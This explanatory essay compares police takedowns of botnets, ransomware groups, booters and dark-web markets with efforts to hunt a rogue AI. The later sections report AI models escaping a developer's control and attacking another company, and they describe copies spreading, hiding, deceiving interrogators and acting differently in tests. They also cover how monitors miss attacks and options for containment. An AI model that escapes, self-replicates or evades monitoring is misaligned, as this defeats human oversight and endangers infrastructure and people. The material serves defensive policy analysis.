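In January 2021, police from eight countries took over Emotet's network of several hundred servers "from the inside", in the words of Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police got into the servers and found the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that had apparently been infected since April 2020. They replaced the malware on the servers with their own file,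 which infected computers downloaded as part of a routine Emotet update. The file stopped those computers from communicating with the operators, but it did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

Ukrainian police raided a home and identified two suspects, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). The alleged leader, known only as "Odd", got away, and SC Media reported in 2024 that police were still asking the public to help identify him.

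Emotet returned in mid-November 2021 but sent no spam at first. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that its operators got their first group of infected machines from the gang behind TrickBot, another botnet. TrickBot had once been among the criminal operations that benefited from Emotet's break-ins. Emotet's business partners could still help it rebuild after the police removed its machines.

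The new botnet was much smaller. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022), a security company's report, counted about 130,000 infected computers by early March 2022, or 8 percent of the 1.6 million in the earlier police count. The police count covers nine and a half months and the company's covers less than four, so comparing the totals understates the recovery. Per month, the new Emotet was infecting computers at about a fifth of the old rate, though this is a rough guide because the two counts also used different methods.

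*Keeping Up with the Emotets* (2023) tracked Emotet's attacks through the first half of 2022 and concluded that its operators had built several layers of infrastructure that could withstand takedowns. The security company ESET saw Emotet's spam campaigns stop abruptly in April 2023.

### LockBit and its affiliates

LockBit ran ransomware as a kind of franchise. A core group wrote the software and ran a website that published stolen files if victims refused to pay. Outsiders called affiliates broke into the victims' systems and split the ransoms with the core group. Affiliates had to trust the core group to pay them and keep their identities secret.

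Britain's National Crime Agency secretly got into LockBit's systems and, with the FBI and others, took them over on February 19, 2024. The seizures included 34 servers, the source code for LockBit's software and more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files, according to ForkLog. The authorities also froze about 200 cryptocurrency accounts. At France's request, police arrested one suspect in Poland and another in Ukraine, according to Computer Weekly's *LockBit gang members arrested in Poland and Ukraine*.

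The agencies then set out to embarrass the group. They kept LockBit's website online and filled it with information about LockBit (Dissent, 2024, *Updating*). The NCA's director, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, said the operation had damaged the credibility of a group that "depended on secrecy and anonymity". The NCA also announced that it had found stolen files from victims who had paid to have them deleted, which gave future victims a good reason not to pay. In May 2024 the authorities named the group's administrator, "LockBitSupp", as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. The United States charged him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

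LockBit had a new website within a week. But the NCA said in May that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain by 73 percent. It also accused the group of padding the new site with old victims. The NCA was assessing its own operation, as Task Force 714's commanders did in Iraq, and nobody else has the affiliate records. Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025) described a lasting effect on the ransomware economy a year after the takedown.

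In October 2024 Europol announced the arrests of a suspected LockBit developer, two people in Britain and the administrator of a hosting service the group used, according to Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut*. Spanish officers had also seized nine more servers. LockBit still released a new version of its software in September 2025. Weakening LockBit doesn't necessarily reduce ransomware, because affiliates can take their skills to a rival.

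### Six weeks fewer attacks

The most careful measurements of takedowns concern booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are teenagers trying to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied two waves of seizures with help from the police who carried them out. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Of these, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones.

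To estimate the effect on attacks, Vu and colleagues fitted a model to weekly counts from four sources. In simplified form,

ln(expected attacks) = trend + season + *β* × TAKEDOWN

TAKEDOWN is 1 in the weeks when the seizures might have had an effect and 0 otherwise, so the estimated drop is 1 − exp(*β*). The model has a similar term for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Converting its coefficients into percentages gives the last two columns:

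| Source of the count | Attacks a week, before and after | Change in the model | Change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers, first network | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| Decoy servers, second network | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% |
| Network security company | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% |

Vu and colleagues put the drop in attacks at 20 to 40 percent. In two of the four counts, however, the model shows almost the same drop a year earlier, when there were no seizures. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and the two years of data include only two Christmases, which makes it hard to separate the seasonal decline from the takedown's effect. Vu and colleagues accept that the takedown alone may have reduced attacks by less than they estimate.

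Attacks were back to their old level after about six weeks. A 30 percent drop that lasts six weeks prevents only about 3.5 percent of a year's attacks. The second wave suggests that repeating the operation every six weeks would not work for long. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks showed no clear change. Operators who had already been through one seizure were quicker to set up a new address.

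New, smaller booters accounted for most of the recovery. Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. Similarly, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic after an earlier operation, in which the FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018.

A much cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in Britain who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat during the campaign while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. The warnings may have discouraged some people from becoming customers at all, whereas seizing a booter leaves its customers looking for another one.

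### Buyers who move next door

Dark-web markets, where people trade drugs and stolen data for cryptocurrency, recover even faster. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues followed 133 million Bitcoin transactions through 24 market closures. Total trade across the markets fell after each closure but recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. Five days after a closure, 85 percent of the users who would normally have returned to the closed market were trading on another one.

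About two-thirds of the users who moved went to the same rival, usually the one with the most trade. The people who stopped trading were mostly minor customers. The typical user who moved had traded ten times as much as the typical user who didn't.

Police raids caused only nine of the 24 closures, so these averages are weaker evidence about police action than they seem. In 12 other cases the administrators ran off with their customers' money, and three markets closed voluntarily. A raid could frighten users more than a theft does, since the police may have their names.

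Police have also set a trap for users who move to a rival market after a closure. In 2017, in Operation Bayonet, Dutch police secretly took control of a market called Hansa before American authorities closed AlphaBay, the largest market at the time. AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa, where the police were watching them. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) reports that the number of sellers then dropped significantly, whether they sold through markets, directly to customers or both. The number of buyers also fell. This is more promising than the result of an ordinary closure, though the people who left may again have been those who traded least.

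### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, European and North American police have run a series of takedowns called Operation Endgame. Like Emotet, most of the targets get into computers so that other criminals can install ransomware. Police aim to hit suppliers that many gangs share. In the first round, they arrested four people and seized more than 2,000 web addresses, according to CyberScoop.

Police have had to act against several targets more than once. They targeted Bumblebee and TrickBot in May 2024 and again in May 2025 (Riehle, *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*). The 2025 round took down about 300 servers and led to 20 arrest warrants. In June 2026 police disabled 326 servers belonging to three malware services, including a password stealer called StealC (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). Less than five months later they had to remove another 102 StealC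 servers (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026).

The repeat visits show that the operators rebuilt, but also that the police came back, which Krebs on Security (2024) notes had often not happened after earlier takedowns. Some of what police seized led to new targets, much as a captured phone did in Iraq. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes how a database from the first round helped police find people who had paid for access to infected computers.

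Nobody has yet measured the effects of Endgame as Vu and colleagues did for booter takedowns. Police have announced counts of servers, web addresses and stolen passwords, but these figures measure how much the police did and don't show how many ransomware attacks the operation prevented.

### Machines, people, money and trust

Servers and web addresses are cheap to replace, so seizing only these usually disrupts a network for days or weeks. Emotet stayed offline for almost ten months because the police also took control of the hijacked computers in its network, which its operators had spent years collecting. Price argues that killing a leader works only if he is hard to replace, and the same condition applies to machines.

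The effect of arrests is harder to measure, because police usually arrest people on the same day they seize the servers. Vu and colleagues suspect that arresting individuals in a competitive market mainly helps their competitors. That argument is weaker for a group like LockBit, whose affiliates depended on one administrator, but the police have never caught him, so the effect of arresting him is unknown.

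Freezing money has worked at least once. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, their income fell significantly, and they switched to cryptocurrency. Police can now interfere with cryptocurrency too. In June 2026, Endgame investigators flagged more than €41 million in criminal cryptocurrency to restrict its use, according to Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026). It is unknown whether this slowed any of the gangs.

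Exposure weakens trust between partners, like the fear of informers among militants in Pakistan. The NCA also tried it against booters, by running fake booter sites that warned anyone who registered. People on a popular hacking forum became more afraid of arrest than they had been five years before, but attacks recovered in six weeks. A LockBit affiliate has more reason than a booter customer to leave once the police have read the group's files, because he risks prison and a share of a large ransom, rather than a few dollars and perhaps a visit from the police.

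The Emotet takedown caused the longest complete interruption among these cases. LockBit's exposure seems to have done the longest-lasting damage, but the evidence comes mainly from the NCA, and the exposure came with seizures, arrests and sanctions. In the academic studies, the longest effect came from six months of warning advertisements, which worked only while the NCA kept paying for them.

### Operators out of reach

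Many of these operators live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. Khoroshev is free although the authorities have published his name and photograph. CrowdStrike believes the group behind Sality works from the Russian region of Bashkortostan, and police announced no arrests when they broke up the botnet. Like the Taliban's leaders in Quetta, these operators can rebuild from across the border even if they lose everything on the other side.

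Criminal networks can also move their equipment out of reach. In the first wave of booter seizures, 88 percent of the web addresses were registered in the United States, where the FBI could get a court to order their transfer. By the second wave, that share had fallen to 69 percent.

Authorities can still put pressure on an operator who stays in his home country. Sanctions can make it illegal for victims to pay him, and he risks arrest if he travels abroad. In October 2026, police in Tokyo arrested a man whom German investigators consider a leader of Qilin, a Russian group accused of extorting nearly 4,000 companies. Investigators had spent months inside the group's systems, according to n-tv's *NRW-Polizei gelingt "historischer Erfolg" gegen russische Hacker* (2026). If Qilin depended on him as LockBit did on its administrator, Khoroshev, the coming months will show how arresting such a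 leader affects a group. LockBit couldn't provide that test because Khoroshev is still free.

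## Could a rogue AI, or the people behind it, be hunted in the same way?

A botnet can spread by itself, but a person decides what it does, and police can look for that person. A rogue AI, an AI system that no legitimate operator controls, might have no such person behind it. Analysts worry that such a system could copy its weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the model, onto machines its developer doesn't control. The copies might run on rented servers, hacked company computers and home devices in many countries, and each could plan, act and make more copies.

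In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still described a full escape as hypothetical.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts rogue systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. A capable system that has only just escaped still depends on a few identifiable computers, so its pursuers have a short time to catch it. A swarm of weaker copies, spread across cloud servers and personal devices, would be less dangerous but hard to eradicate. The worst case is a capable system that has already spread widely and prepared for attempts to shut it down.

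### Three responses with global reach

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice in the worst case, in which a rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatening a catastrophe.

Vermeer's most targeted option is a "hunter/killer AI", which would break into the machines where the rogue AI was running, delete it and move on to other machines. It would have to beat an opponent that adapts while staying under human control, and he suspects that no system could do both. Restrictions that keep the hunter obedient may make it too weak to win, but without them it could become a second rogue AI.

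An AI hunting a rogue AI would have one major advantage in computing power. Its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power by breaking into scattered devices. If an AI's ability depends mostly on computing power, this could make up for the restrictions on the hunter.

Vermeer also describes a cruder tool, "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These self-copying programs would spread everywhere and use up computing power that the rogue AI would otherwise use. They would ideally contain a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to shut them down. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than his other two options and would do less damage to infrastructure. But both tools are still only ideas, and digital vermin would presumably slow down hospitals' and banks' computers too.

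The second option is to shut down the internet so that copies can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes of its own.
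- **Names.** Thirteen root servers support the directory that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Twelve organizations run them, nine of them based in the United States. Many other servers keep copies of the directory, though, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numbers directly.
- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 places where networks connect to each other and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still work.

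A shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. People would still have to delete every copy, and organize that work without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt financial systems, traffic control, emergency services and the armed forces.

The last resort is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that sends a surge of voltage through wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna and could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, reducing the voltage in the same antenna to 50 volts, and large data centers may have similar protection.

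The pulse would also be strong only over about 100,000 square kilometers beneath each explosion. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150 warheads, detonated with pauses between them to let the atmosphere recover. The attack could cripple the power grids and telephone networks that people would need to survive and to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable.

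He suggests combining the options by deploying hunter AI first, then shutting down the internet to stop surviving copies from spreading. The order matters because the hunter would travel over the same networks as its target, and a shutdown could strand both.

Vermeer requires global reach, which excludes local measures such as cutting power to one data center. Those measures are closer to the find, fix, finish cycle because they require knowing where the target is. A government that can't find the copies of the AI could still shut down the internet or use a nuclear pulse.

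### Who is responsible?

A government would first have to recognize that it was facing a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. The scenario opened with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

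Participants wanted very different responses depending on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government that mobilized against China in the first week would have had trouble asking for that help a week later.

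Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Participants also wanted a way to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, and secure communications in case the agents had taken over ordinary networks.

Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. The scenario made that view more likely, since the agents had already spread worldwide by the time anyone identified them. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know in a crisis than of which responses would work.

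Other RAND researchers, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments are poorly prepared to notice such a crisis. There is no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection relies on developers' monitoring and on pre-release tests, but a model may behave differently in a test. If an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, attempts to contain it may fail.

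Developers have since tried to react faster. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor at OpenAI now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face.

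Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten trials, and it missed 20 of them every time. Such systems monitor a company's own agents, so they can help prevent an escape but would be little use for finding a copy already running elsewhere.

### Copies without a leader

Price argued that decapitation works only if the leader matters to the group and is hard to replace. Neither he nor Vermeer compares militants with copies of an AI system, but if the comparison holds, a group of identical copies would meet neither condition. Any copy could do another's work, and a replacement would need no training or charisma. Al-Qaeda in Iraq took about a week to replace Zarqawi, while a rogue AI could replace a lost copy as soon as a new one finished transferring.

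Copies might also need fewer orders than militants do. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* suggests that each copy would know the others think as it does, so they could trust one another and make plans without communicating. Shapiro's model supports this, since a boss who is certain his operatives agree with him has no reason to send orders that an enemy could intercept.

Copies of a rogue AI would probably still need to communicate. Two copies on different machines see different things, so even if they have the same aims, one might not know what the other has already done. Both might try to steal from the same bank account, or each might leave a job to the other. Investigators could look for the messages that copies send to divide up the work. Copies that learn from experience might also come to disagree.

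The same essay cites an estimate by the researcher Holden Karnofsky that the computer used to train a human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it. A fugitive AI would no longer have access to that computer, so the number of copies it could run would depend on how much hardware it could rent or steal.

### What the copies would need

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced rogue AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. It might be able to keep running in one place with only some of these. It would probably also need money and accounts to rent servers.

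These needs give hunters something to look for, since a server uses electricity and its owner expects payment. Just as the person who rents a militant group's safe houses can be a better target than its leader, a rogue AI's cloud accounts might be a better target than any one copy of it. Colin Clarke's argument that militant groups survive the loss of a leader more easily than the loss of supplies should apply even more strongly to a rogue AI, which can't run without a computer.

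The most capable models are easier to find because they are so large. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. At 100 megabits a second, a 500-gigabyte model takes about 11 hours to copy.

Smaller models could hide more easily. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026), Anthropic researchers warned in October 2026 that small models could soon spread by themselves across insecure household devices, though current ones were unreliable. A rogue AI might therefore have to choose between being capable and being hard to find, much as militant leaders must choose between control and secrecy, but that choice will become easier as small models improve.

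Authorities could also make computing power harder to get. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, for AI chips that run only with valid authorization. If the restriction worked, a rogue AI that lost its authorized chips would have trouble replacing them. But countries with access to the chips would have to agree on the system, and older chips without the restriction would still work.

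Cutting off these resources could stop a rogue AI without destroying it. Gruetzemacher warns that it might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and restart when governments relaxed their restrictions. A dormant copy needs no money and little or no electricity, so the clues that expose a working copy would be missing.

### Questioning a captured copy

Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to be able to capture and study versions of the rogue AI. Studying a captured copy could be much more useful than questioning a prisoner, though Smith and colleagues don't make this comparison.

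Cut-outs limit what a captured militant can reveal, but a captured copy of an AI might reveal where other copies are even if it has never contacted them, because they would tend to make the same choices. Analysts could put it in a simulated network, watch where it hid and then search similar places in the real one. They could also restart it from the same saved state and question it a thousand times, and it would not remember the earlier attempts. The CIA learned from Abu Faraj al-Libi's lie about bin Laden's courier only because another prisoner had already described the courier. Analysts could compare a captured copy's answers across many interrogations.

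Studying one copy to find the others might not work. Models can behave differently in tests, so the copy might deliberately hide in places the others would not. If the copies chose their hiding places at random, studying one would reveal the method but not the locations. The copies might also have changed since they separated. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system could try to deceive or persuade the people working to eliminate it.

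If analysts found a flaw in how one copy of a rogue AI concealed itself, and other copies shared that flaw, they might find thousands of them within hours. Arresting one member of a militant network rarely exposes so many others.

### Could other AI systems do the hunting?

Some writers expect well-behaved AI systems to greatly outnumber a rogue one. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, a system that is far more capable than people and has aims that conflict with theirs. He also considers detection more important than prevention. The discussion under the LessWrong version considers a world in which a small fraction of AI systems are misaligned, which would make some detection always necessary. One reader objects that Barak's case for humanity's survival is missing a lot.

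Others have suggested using AI systems to hunt a rogue AI. *Environments for killing AIs* imagines several AI systems that agree to limit how fast they improve themselves and form a "posse" against any that breaks the agreement. *The AI Kill Switch is Dead* proposes loyal "Hunter AIs" that would patrol the internet, along with a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

*Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* gives two conditions for defending against hostile AI with another AI. People must know how to make the defending AI reliably good, which they currently don't, and it must keep a strong advantage over any hostile system. More computing power might not be enough if attacking is much easier than defending, just as infecting people may be easier than curing them. A group of defenders strong enough to guarantee safety could also hold a dangerous amount of power.

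Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, reject the idea that a superintelligence would be all but omnipotent, because it would still be bound by the limits of computation and physics. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that such safeguards, if they worked, would also stop a superintelligence that obeyed a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. That is a lot to expect, and an attacker may still have plenty of room within the limits of physics.

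Pessimists often focus on the possibility that a single copy survives. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in which the players unplugged all the servers in the world and still lost. Locking everything down took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it could probably find a way to regain power, but that judgment depended heavily on how capable they assumed the AI was.

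Finding every copy would be difficult. If there are 1,000 hidden copies and hunters have a 99 percent chance of finding each one, they will miss ten on average. If each search is independent, the chance of finding all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If only one survives and the number of copies then doubles daily, there will be more than 1,000 again in ten days.

Searches for identical copies may not be independent, however, because what exposes one copy may expose many others. A surviving copy might also be unable to spread if hunters had closed its accounts and fixed the security flaws it used. Gruetzemacher accepts that a rogue AI may survive containment, as long as it can't operate freely.

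Al-Qaeda in Iraq recovered after the raids stopped, and Gruetzemacher expects a rogue AI to do the same if governments lift their containment restrictions before eliminating it. He would use hunter AI mainly while those restrictions are in place, to remove the surviving copies before restoring the networks. He argues that it is less suited to the initial emergency because it can't immediately cut off a rogue system's power or computing.

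Hunters would also have to act quickly without making too many mistakes. If the software can copy itself in hours or less, people might not have time to approve each deletion. But a detector that scanned a billion devices and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms. Wiping those machines automatically could shut down hospitals and factories, and a rogue AI might try to provoke such mistakes.

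### Arresting the people behind it

A rogue AI may have human sponsors, people or groups that knowingly build, host, fund or protect it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, warns in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that if a recipe for a rogue AI became widely available, one or a few genocidal people could build one. He also thinks developers might create one by accident. In that case there would be no conspirators to arrest, and the developers would probably help hunt it.

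The evidence about militants should apply better to a rogue AI's sponsors than to the AI itself. Sponsors can't copy themselves, and police can arrest them, freeze their bank accounts and question their associates. A sponsor who rents servers for the AI may know where they are, which is a good reason to capture him alive. If the AI depends on him for money and legal identities, finding him may matter as much as finding bin Laden's courier did.

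A group that wants to build its own advanced AI also needs skilled engineers and many chips. Losing an engineer could delay the group more than losing its leader, as with a militant group with only one bomb-maker. But once the AI is capable enough, it might do the engineer's work itself or hire people who don't know who they are working for.

The timing of arrests could matter more than the rank of the people arrested. Arresting a few people and seizing their computers might end the project if it happens before the AI spreads. After that, the same arrests would remove some of the AI's helpers but leave its copies running.

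### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons program

Police faced a similar timing problem with the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and recruited young scientists to make weapons. The sect bought chemicals and equipment through front companies. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax failed, but the chemist Masami Tsuchiya learned to make the nerve agent sarin. The sect then built a factory near Mount Fuji to produce it by the ton.

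In June 1994, members of the sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was among the victims. That November, tests found traces of sarin production in soil near the sect's compound, and a newspaper reported the finding on January 1, 1995. The sect then destroyed most of its sarin.

Police planned to raid the sect on March 22, but the sect learned that a raid was coming. On March 20, members released hastily made, impure sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

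About 2,500 officers raided the sect's properties two days later, and police arrested Tsuchiya in April. In early May, members who were still free left a device for making cyanide gas at one of Tokyo's busiest stations, but it failed to release the gas. Police found Asahara hiding at the compound on May 16 and arrested him. The same day, a parcel bomb from the sect badly injured a city official. The sect never carried out another chemical attack.

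Asahara's arrest probably did little to end the weapons program, because police had already seized the factory and caught the chemist. It may have done more to drive away the sect's followers, most of whom left. But police arrested hundreds of members that year, so it is hard to isolate the effect of his arrest.

Police raided Aum Shinrikyo nine months after its first deadly sarin attack and four months after the soil tests. A similar delay could be worse with a rogue AI. Sarin doesn't copy itself, and police could seize the factory that made it. If the group had released a self-copying AI instead, the copies could have kept running after every member was in prison.

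The approaching raid also prompted the subway attack. A group with a rogue AI might likewise release it if they expected a raid, so police would need to seize the group's computers and arrest its members at the same moment, without warning.

### When the sponsor is a state

The comparison with Aum Shinrikyo fails if the sponsor is a state. If a government operates and controls the AI, the system is a weapon rather than a rogue AI, and other governments have to respond as they would to any hostile state. The case is harder if a government shelters a system it wrongly believes it controls, or protects the people who run it.

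If a large state is behind a rogue AI, foreign police can't arrest the officials responsible, just as they can't arrest ransomware operators who stay in Russia. Killing the officials could start a war, and a government has ministries and rules of succession to replace those it loses. A large state also has its own data centers and power stations, so cutting off the AI's supplies would mean attacking that infrastructure or restricting the state's trade.

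Outsiders would have to deter the host government or persuade it to cooperate. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise thought the United States should set up a private channel to China before any such crisis. A host government might cooperate if it feared that the AI would spread through the country's banks and power grid. To convince it, outsiders might have to show how they had traced the AI's copies. If the AI was already reading the government's messages, it could learn from them how to hide its copies better.
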